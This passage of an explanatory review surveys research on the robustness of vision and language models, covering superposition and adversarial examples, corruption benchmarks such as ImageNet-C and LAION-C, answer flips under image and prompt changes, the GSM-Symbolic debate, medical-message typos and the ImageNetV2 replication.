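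The arrangement of the arrows matters as well as their number. The 120-degree arrangement works if the network only has to identify the strongest of the three features. Each reading equals 1.5 times the feature's strength minus half the total strength of all three, so the strongest feature always has the highest reading.

### Does superposition cause fragility?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which again suggests that the arrangement of features affects vulnerability. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average overlap between features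 was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

Nobody knows the true list of features in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of learned features, on versions of ResNet-18. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They say they can think of no other cause, but that is weak evidence that none exists. They also found that a PGD attack increased the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by disturbing many overlapping features at once.

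*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) uses a task built so that the correct answer can be calculated after any attack. Each input holds several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A narrow layer forces the network to store the classes in overlapping directions. The overlaps predict the best attack, and the perturbations that PGD found pointed almost exactly in the predicted direction (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When the layer had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

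Their task also gives another explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data made every network arrange the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Two networks can therefore share a weakness because they store information in the same way, and Crawford and colleagues' test would count this kind of shared flaw as a feature.

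Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, a common type of image network, by comparing each attack's effect on the classes with the effect predicted from overlaps in the last layer. When the network represented CIFAR-10's ten classes in two dimensions, the correlation was 0.89. With ten dimensions it was 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

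Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that a network can become more robust without reducing superposition. They estimated how many features a layer uses from how evenly an autoencoder's activity is spread. Adversarial training as much as doubled this number on two-class tasks but cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their features while deep layers gained up to four times as many. The researchers suggest that networks with spare capacity add defensive features, while those without it have to drop some. These results contradict the prediction that robustness always requires less superposition, but they don't rule out superposition as a cause of sensitivity, because a network could store more features in a less harmful arrangement.

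*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) connects superposition with non-robust features. Elimadi gave small networks 100 synthetic features, 30 strong and 70 faint, with the faint ones standing in for non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels he tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at two of them. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because it discards non-robust features, leaving the network fewer features to store.

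The result is clean partly because of how the experiment was designed. The strong features were 30 times the size of the faint ones, which never exceeded 0.2. With Elimadi's settings, the attacker's budget is about 1, enough to completely erase or fake any faint feature. The networks also reconstructed their inputs instead of classifying them. The experiment shows that adversarial training can remove features this easy to attack, but not that the non-robust features of real photographs are simply faint.

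### An experiment to separate the explanations

Much of this evidence fits more than one explanation. Non-robust features describe which patterns an attack uses, and superposition describes how the network stores them. Superposition could also explain the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations activate overlapping combinations of useful features, and that a new network can learn those features from the perturbations. High dimensionality helps an attacker under either explanation.

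The accounts conflict over what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, it depends on the data and the attacker's budget. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether it overlaps with the directions that decide the class. The way to find out is to vary the data and the storage separately, while keeping the error rate and the attack the same:

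| | Superposition allowed | Superposition prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features in the data | Fragile on every account | Fragile if non-robust features are enough |
| No non-robust features in the data | Fragile if superposition is enough | Fragile if high dimensions and a few errors are enough |

Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic task roughly covers the bottom row, since all its inputs openly count towards the correct answer. Networks trained on it were fragile when they had superposition, and no attack succeeded on those without it. A test in the top right cell would best separate non-robust features from superposition as explanations, but Elimadi's experiment isn't such a test, because his networks still had to fit 100 features into 20 dimensions.

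Filling that cell with a result on real photographs would require a network that classifies them well without superposition in any layer. Gorton and Lewis know of no way to control superposition in a full-sized network. Bereska and colleagues propose limiting it through the design of the layers and then measuring robustness. Stevinson and colleagues widened only the last layer, which leaves superposition possible in all the earlier ones. Widening it also lowered the error rate, as clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 59% at two dimensions to 89% at ten.

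## How often do noise, blur and weather change the output?

Camera shake and lens fog alter images independently of a model's gradient. Random noise is far less likely to change the output than a deliberate change of the same size aimed at the model, but it is often much larger because nobody is trying to hide it. How often image damage changes the output depends mostly on the type of damage, and how bad the image looks to a person is a poor predictor.

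### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which uses a fixed set of corruptions so that researchers can't pick the ones that suit their own models. It applies 15 types of simulated damage to each of ImageNet's validation photographs, at five levels of severity. The types are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects, such as pixelation and JPEG compression.

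Fog hides objects more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for the two are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet:

corruption error = model's error summed over five severities / AlexNet's error summed over five severities

The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error. A second version, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it measures how much worse the model gets. Suppose corruption raises AlexNet's error from 40% to 80%, and a newer model's from 20% to 62%. The newer model's corruption error is 62/80, or 78%. But its error rose by 42 points and AlexNet's by 40, so its relative corruption error is 42/40, or 105%. The real figures for ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, were very similar, at 76.7% and 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich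 concluded that most of the apparent gain in robustness came from better accuracy on clean images.

The ImageNet-P benchmark measures the flip rate, the share of predictions that change when the input changes but its meaning doesn't. It uses short sequences of images in which each frame differs slightly from the one before. When the image's scale changed a little at each step, ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

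The published ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so each has a second, faint corruption. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained a network on noisy photographs and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise. It classified 57% of the images correctly when they added the noise themselves, but only 10% when they used the compressed published files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

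### Artificial and real weather

Testing a model on photographs with artificial snow is useful only if the results predict how real snow affects its output. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues checked this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), using models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car and so on. They tested each model on artificially corrupted street photographs and on real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow.

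Average scores on the two sets correlated at 0.76, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.87 for snow alone but only 0.35 for fog. Artificial brightness changes barely predicted performance at night (0.27), perhaps because changing the brightness of a daytime photograph doesn't add headlights. Oddly, artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. These correlations show how well the tests rank models. A model could rank first on both sets and still lose far more accuracy in real fog than in artificial fog.

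### LAION-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, because they wanted to know how models handle unfamiliar damage. That request was reasonable when models were trained on ImageNet's curated photographs, but many are now trained on huge collections of web images, which include plenty of blurred, snowy and badly compressed ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found images that resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. A good ImageNet-C score may therefore mean only that a model was trained on similar damage. The score is still useful to someone whose camera produces ordinary blur, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles damage that was not in its training data.

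Li and colleagues designed six distortions too strange to be common on the web. Each has five levels, and at the hardest level either people or a standard vision model could do no better than guess. The task was to sort photographs into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair.

For comparison, 19 people did the same task in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on a class. Each person worked on two of the distortions, so only about six people saw each distortion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers averaged over the five levels. Guessing would score about 6%. The best model and the best person can differ from row to row.

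| Distortion | What it does | Best vision model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short line segments | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
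| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | Covers the image with 100 to 1,200 patches of other photographs | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

The best single model averaged 67.5% across all six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person. A few years earlier, people had done much better than any model on unfamiliar distortions. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024 that newer ones have since overtaken, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%.

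The models' largest leads need careful interpretation because stickers cover about 92% of the object at the highest level, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models recognise the background instead. That shortcut would fail if the object appeared somewhere unusual. Models and people also made mistakes on rather different images. Their agreement stayed below about 0.45 on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

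Despite the low scores, the distorted images still contain enough information for a model to classify most of them. When Li and colleagues trained one large model on the distortions, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. They did this only to show that the task was solvable, since training on LAION-C defeats the benchmark's purpose.

### Severity is a poor guide

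A vision-language model answers questions about images in words. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open vision-language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used 42 corruptions at three severities, plus seven simple operations such as turning the image upside down.

On MMBench, a multiple-choice test that depends heavily on the images, between 64% and 90% of mild corruptions lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point, depending on the model. Fog, snow and rain were not among the five most harmful corruptions for any of the nine models in the main comparison. But artificial fog poorly predicts the effects of real fog, so this result is only slightly reassuring about real weather.

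A few corruptions lowered accuracy sharply. The mildest "glass blur", which looks like a view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1 points on average, while the strongest darkening lowered it by only 1.6. For the Qwen3-VL models, glass blur became less harmful as it got stronger, with losses of 7.0, 5.6 and 4.1 points at the three severities. The strongest upsampling, which resamples the image and fills in pixels by interpolation, was the worst corruption for every model and lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points.

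Saxena and colleagues suggest that this happens because most of these models cut an image into small patches before processing it. Noise or a colour change leaves the contents of each patch in place, but glass blur and resampling rearrange or distort them. This explanation fits the pattern, but they offer it only as a hypothesis.

Measured failure rates also depend on the choice of questions. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers 13 models and 80,655 corrupted image–question pairs, but its questions over-represent images that are sensitive to corruption. Its failure rates therefore can't be used as estimates for ordinary images.

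### Counting flipped answers

A drop in accuracy understates how often answers change, because some changes turn a wrong answer into a right one. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) counted the changes directly. Their main model was the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-2B, and their questions came from SEEDBench, a multiple-choice test about images. They took the model's most probable option as its answer to avoid the randomness of generated text. They ran the experiment once on each of four different sets of 3,500 images.

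Each image had 24 altered versions, made by shifting, cropping, padding, shrinking or rotating it, or by adding text. Shifts of up to 16 pixels changed 6.2% of answers, and rotations of 30 degrees changed 12.2%. Text overlays had the largest effect, at 19.2%. The added text said that the answer was a letter the model had not chosen. Random text in the same box changed only 6.4% of answers, and an empty box changed 4.3%, so most of the effect came from the meaning of the words. The 19.2% figure is therefore closer to the success rate of a crude attack than to the effect of bad weather.

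Rotating an image can change the right answer to a question about left and right. Wani and colleagues therefore also tried corruptions that don't move anything in the image, using 100 images from another test. Gaussian blur flipped 8.0% of answers, JPEG compression 7.4%, motion blur 4.3% and Gaussian noise 2.9%. Brightness and contrast changes flipped at most 1.8%. These figures are the most relevant to the ordinary image damage cameras produce, but they come from very few images.

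In the main experiment, the average flip rate was 7.9%, but the flips were concentrated in a minority of images. 37.6% of images had at least one flip among their 24 versions, and these images averaged about five flips each. If flips were independent and equally likely for all images, about 86% of images would have had at least one.

Accuracy barely reflects how often outputs change. In one set of 27,944 shifted images, about 6% of answers changed, but accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points because 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 went from wrong to right.

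### The same answer from a different internal state

Wani and colleagues also compared the model's representations of the inputs, which are lists of numbers from its final layer. They used cosine similarity, where 1 is again a perfect match. Just before the model answered a multiple-choice question, the similarity was 0.995 if the image had been shifted and 0.918 if text had been overlaid on it. When the model answered in its own words, overlays moved the answer's representation by 78% of the average distance between unrelated images, while shifts, crops and rotations moved it by less than 9% of that distance.

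About four in five overlays left the chosen option unchanged, so much of this movement probably happened without changing the answer. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model processed the image in the same way. However, part of the 78% figure may reflect differences in how the model worded its answer, and the corresponding figure for another model, Gemma-3-4B, was only 18%. Movement isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that can read should register new text in an image. Wani and colleagues regard it as a warning of hidden fragility, and they did find that alterations that changed the answer tended to disturb the representation's spatial structure more than those that didn't.

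### Do larger models do better?

In this experiment, larger models were usually more accurate but not more stable. The table gives percentages on SEEDBench.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Answers flipped by text overlays | Images with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7 | 19.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4 | 27.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7 | 19.6 | 39.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0 | 7.6 | 19.9 |
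| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0 | 20.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0 | 31.6 | 67.1 |

Qwen3-VL-32B was even less stable, but its accuracy fell to 44.1% under this scoring method, so it isn't a fair test of the effect of size. A low flip rate can also be misleading, because a model that always picked option A would never flip.

Other results favour larger models. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that larger versions of the same network design had lower corruption error, even relative to their accuracy on clean images. Saxena and colleagues found that on MMBench, a tenfold increase in parameters went with an average accuracy loss 0.4 to 1.4 points smaller. On their second test, which relies more on reasoning, the larger Qwen3-VL models lost more accuracy. Each of these trends rests on two or three models. Among these small open models, larger ones aren't reliably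 more stable, and the results may not carry over to the much larger systems companies now sell.

### From noise errors to the nearest error

Errors under random noise also reveal something about aimed attacks. Suppose a model classifies an image correctly, and the region where it errs begins at a flat boundary a distance d away. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is also normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. The model therefore errs whenever it exceeds d, which gives

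error rate under noise = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a share of the normal distribution. Solving for d gives the relation that Ford and colleagues use:

d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(error rate under noise)

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each value is on a scale from 0 to 1, σ is 0.1, and the model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong. Then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, and d, the distance from the image to an error, is 0.23. The noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39, so the error is about 167 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the image would alter each value by 0.0006, less than a fifth of one grey level.

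As with the two spheres, the distance to the nearest error grows only slowly as errors become rarer. If the model failed on one noisy copy in a million, the nearest error would still be only 0.48 away.

Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the nearest errors that PGD could find for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Most results were close to the prediction. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect, given how often the networks fail in noise. They also found that several defences that only hid gradients did no better in noise than an ordinary network, so a simple noise test could have exposed them.

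But real boundaries aren't flat, and an image can have several nearby. For a photograph of a panda, the relation predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, based on the 0.1% of noisy copies that the network classified as a miniature poodle. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189. An attack free to produce any wrong class found one at only 0.024, where the network classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur.

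A curved boundary can also put errors much further away. If a model erred only when the noise was longer than 38.96, it would err on about 1% of noisy copies in the example above, but the nearest error would be 38.96 from the clean image instead of 0.23. For a boundary of any shape, a theorem shows that at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.23 of an error. Concluding that the clean image is also that close to an error requires assuming a flat boundary.

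The relation also covers only Gaussian noise, and other corruptions can have quite different effects. Ford and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that adversarial training had made more robust to both noise and small attacks. Under the most severe contrast change, it classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 86% for an ordinary network.

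## Do language models change their answers when a question is reworded?

Language models, which generate text in response to a written request (a prompt), sometimes change their answers when only the wording changes. Measuring how often this happens is harder than counting changed answers on shifted or blurred photographs, because the tester has to show that the new wording still has the same correct answer. A model can also give different answers to identical prompts, so a changed answer may not be due to the rewording.

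### What counts as the same question?

A change to a text preserves its meaning if the correct answer stays the same. Typing errors, extra spaces, paraphrases, reordered answer options and new names in an arithmetic problem usually preserve meaning. New numbers do so only in a looser sense, because they change the answer but not the steps that lead to it, so the tester has to recalculate the answer for each version.

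Keeping changes to an image small enough leaves the object recognisable, but text has no equivalent limit. The number of altered letters doesn't show whether the meaning has changed. "Take the tablets with food" and "take the tablets without food" differ by three letters but are opposite instructions, while "Swallow these pills at mealtimes" shares almost no words with the first version but gives the same instruction. Each test therefore needs its own evidence that the correct answer hasn't changed.

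One way to study this is to have judges check every paraphrase. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests what models choose to protect, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. A language model paraphrased 285 questions of this kind, and the researchers dropped any paraphrase that either of two judges faulted on any criterion. They then compared answers on the remaining 262.

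### Wording or chance?

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, usually picking each piece at random according to probabilities it has calculated. Some testers remove this randomness by always taking the most probable piece, a method called greedy decoding. Even so, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that repeated greedy runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

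Comparing one answer before a change with one answer after it therefore exaggerates the effect of the wording. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time with wording A and 70% of the time with wording B. If a tester collects one answer to each, the probability that one is right and the other wrong is

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34

But two answers to wording A would differ 18% of the time, and two answers to wording B 42% of the time, an average of 30%. Only 4 of the 34 percentage points come from the change of wording. In general, if the two wordings have success rates p and q, the part due to wording is

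(p − q)²

This is zero when the rates are equal, although the raw flip rate can then be as high as 50%. The tester has to run each wording several times to find p and q.

In the same example, spreading attempts over different wordings raises the chance that at least one answer is right but lowers the chance that all are right. Two attempts at a single wording give at least one right answer 95% of the time and two right answers 65% of the time, averaged over A and B. With one attempt at each wording, the figures are 97% and 63%. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* reports the same pattern with five attempts. Using five wordings instead of one raised the chance of at least one right answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance that all five were right by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Both effects were statistically significant in 11 of 12 settings, so wording affected the answers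 beyond the randomness of sampling.

Random variation between samples can be large when a question has many acceptable answers. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in models' output on creative tasks to repeated sampling.

### Colons, capitals and scoring rules

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the instructions and examples in prompts fixed and varied only the formatting: capital letters, punctuation, spacing and the numbering of options. They wrote rules for which formats counted as equivalent, then tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

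The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. The largest gap, for the open model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. In a separate search over 320 formats with GPT-3.5, the commercial model in the study, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. The format could also change which model was more accurate. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, 14% of the time the other led by at least two points in a different format.

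For most of these results, Sclar and colleagues counted the allowed answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. This avoids random sampling, but it can mark a model wrong when it would have written the right answer in another form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such rigid scoring accounts for much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the rigid method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model compared Gemma-2's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

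Models used as judges can also be sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small GPT models picked the better of two responses to each of ten questions. Rewording the judges' instructions changed the majority choice on two questions for one judge and three for the other. Matching an answer against a known correct one is easier, though, and Hua and colleagues got nearly the same scores from two different judges.

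Their human check showed more variation than their averages suggest. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each set, and 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some of the 12 templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, that share was 48%. As with the shifted images, opposite changes can cancel out in the average. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs.

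### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems. Because it is public, models may have seen its questions during training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 variants of each. They checked that the original values satisfied each template's conditions and gave the original answer, read ten variants per template, and reviewed any question that fewer than two models solved.

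Most of the 25 models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested scored higher on the original questions than on the variants. Changing numbers lowered accuracy more than changing names. Scores also varied across the 50 sets of variants, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

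Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that variation of this size is unsurprising. If a model gets 80% of questions right, its score on a random set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. Across 50 independent sets, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 points by chance. When they tested each model separately, 21 of the 25 showed no significant difference between original questions and variants, three did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. The 21 may still have been affected, because a score on 100 original questions has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

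Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the example template used larger numbers than the original problem, with between 100 and 500 toys instead of 62. They estimated that smaller numbers would raise Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three sums in the problem right from 82.1% to 86.6%. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points on the variants, but it comes from a single template.

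Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers were larger across the whole dataset. They reran 20 of the open models and compared each variant with its own original to account for differences in difficulty between problems. Eight models showed a significant change, but in four of them the change was no longer significant once they allowed for the size of the numbers.

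The effect was much larger in a second *GSM-Symbolic* experiment, where accuracy fell by up to 65% after Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that was meant to be irrelevant. Ivanova and colleagues found this drop significant for every model. But *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) questions whether the clauses were irrelevant. The original problems with added clauses are not public, so this replication had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 judged the added clause truly irrelevant in only 117 of them. One rejected clause said that a later review had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which could well change his total.

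With all 945 clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed roughly the drop that Mirzadeh and colleagues had found. With only the 117 that passed the filter, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A more lenient filter, which kept 36% of the clauses, led to the same conclusion. But filtering may have made the test easier, because a clause that confuses one language model is probably more likely to look ambiguous to another. Human judges would be a better check of whether a clause is ambiguous.

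### Typing errors in patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied a situation where the wording of a question could affect someone's health. They used 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out cases where the patient's gender mattered medically. They then altered each message in nine ways. Software inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions to imitate typing errors, and added spaces or line breaks at 1.5%. A language model made the changes to tone and gender.

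GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered the messages. The researchers collected three answers to each version. They then used the smaller Llama model to classify whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinic, or receive a resource such as a laboratory test.

Models' answers can vary even when the message stays the same, so the researchers compared each altered message's flip rate with the flip rate between repeated answers to the original. The table shows the difference in percentage points for the advice on managing at home, averaged over the four models. The last column counts switches to home care that clinicians judged wrong. Their judgements covered 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit questions.

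| Change to the message | Advice changed | Switched to home care | Wrongly switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
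| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The study gives averages of 7.3, 4.6 and 4.1 points. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home, but the 7-point figure includes changes in both directions. Advice on clinic visits and on tests changed less, by about 3 points each. After the researchers added spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

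Changes in tone may also change a message's meaning. A patient who writes "I think I've developed a rash" may really be less sure than one who writes "I've developed a rash". A typing error is less likely to change the meaning, and it caused one of the smallest increases in wrong advice to stay at home. MIT News reports that in a follow-up study the same changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians, which suggests that the messages still contained the information a reader needed.

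Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis in 1,333 cases, mostly from medical examination questions, presented either as a written summary or as a conversation. Altering the text lowered accuracy by about 7 points on average in every format. Swapping the patient's gender lowered accuracy about as much as typing errors did, even though gender shouldn't matter in these cases. The models may have memorised some of the published questions, in which case any alteration could lower accuracy, but the study did not test this.

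### A definition of a robustly correct answer

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) is a prize competition for models that solve olympiad problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a related contest. Participants must predict, partly from a model's internal activity, whether a model that solves a problem correctly would also solve altered versions of it. The organisers plan to use 180 problems. For each, mathematicians write the solution as a short program that takes the problem's numbers as inputs, so the organisers can generate new versions and calculate their answers.

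This definition of robustness applies to a particular problem, model and type of change, and only if the model solves the original problem. The answer counts as non-robust if the model gets most of the altered versions wrong, and as robust otherwise. To avoid labels that reflect chance, the organisers can drop cases where the model doesn't solve the original consistently in repeated runs, or where the changes have no consistent effect.

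This is a lenient standard. In one of the organisers' examples, rephrasing a geometry problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%. If it solved 60% of the altered versions, its answer would still count as robust. In another, typing errors lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60% to 30%, but a model that solves the original only 60% of the time may not qualify for a label. The organisers chose these examples to show that their changes can cause errors in strong models, so the figures aren't typical rates. One type of change removes information so that the problem has no solution. It tests whether a model detects this, but it changes the correct answer.

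Predicting robustness from a model's internal signals is difficult so far. The organisers tried two simple methods on one eight-billion-parameter model. A classifier based on the model's internal activity was right 58% of the time, and one based on signs of the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Has sensitivity fallen?

Some newer models seem to change their answers less when a question is reworded. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Qwen3 answered rephrased yes-or-no questions almost entirely one way, while the older Llama 3.1 was closer to an even split. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) had four models answer each paraphrase four times and found no reliable shift in how often they chose to protect the living subject. This rate is an average, so individual answers could still have changed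 in both directions.

However, *Brittlebench* (2026) found that harmless changes to prompts still affected accuracy and rankings in recent commercial and open models, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned at length. Hua and colleagues' results are also a reason not to credit newer models with greater stability too quickly. When a model judged the answers, the older open models' average scores on the school science questions were about as stable as those of GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the improvement in stability came from the scoring.

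Researchers would need to run several generations of models repeatedly on the same questions, with the same scoring, to show a real decline. No such published test seems to exist, and none of the available measurements is known to cover GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

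## How do data from the field differ from a laboratory test set?

When a model goes into use, the whole collection of inputs changes, usually in several ways at once, whereas blurring a photograph or rewording a question changes one input at a time. Researchers no longer select the examples, the cameras and backgrounds are new, rare conditions appear, and the data change over time. Field data also tend to arrive in batches of similar examples, so 10,000 of them can contain far less information than 10,000 independent ones.

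### A second ImageNet

Even a careful copy of a test set can produce much lower scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They searched Flickr, which ImageNet's makers had also used, for photographs from a similar period, and gave paid annotators closely matching instructions. Accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower on average on the new photographs. The model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 photographs, chance accounts for a difference of only about one point either way.

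The likely cause was the choice of photographs. Recht and colleagues made three test sets from the same pool of candidate photographs and removed wrongly labelled ones from all three. At least ten annotators judged each candidate, and its selection frequency is the share who picked it as an example of its class.

| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy (points) |
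|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

A decision about how clear-cut the examples should be therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points.

The matched set was also harder than its selection frequencies suggested. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that ten opinions give only a rough estimate of selection frequency. The pool of Flickr candidates probably contained many poor examples, so a photograph picked by seven in ten annotators was more likely to have a true frequency below 70% than above it. ImageNet's makers had already removed most such photographs from the original set. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 annotators, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new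 one. They estimated that correcting for this bias left only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop unexplained. By that estimate, most of the drop came from harder photographs. Models can also face harder photographs in the field, where nobody removes the unclear ones.

### Chairs in odd places

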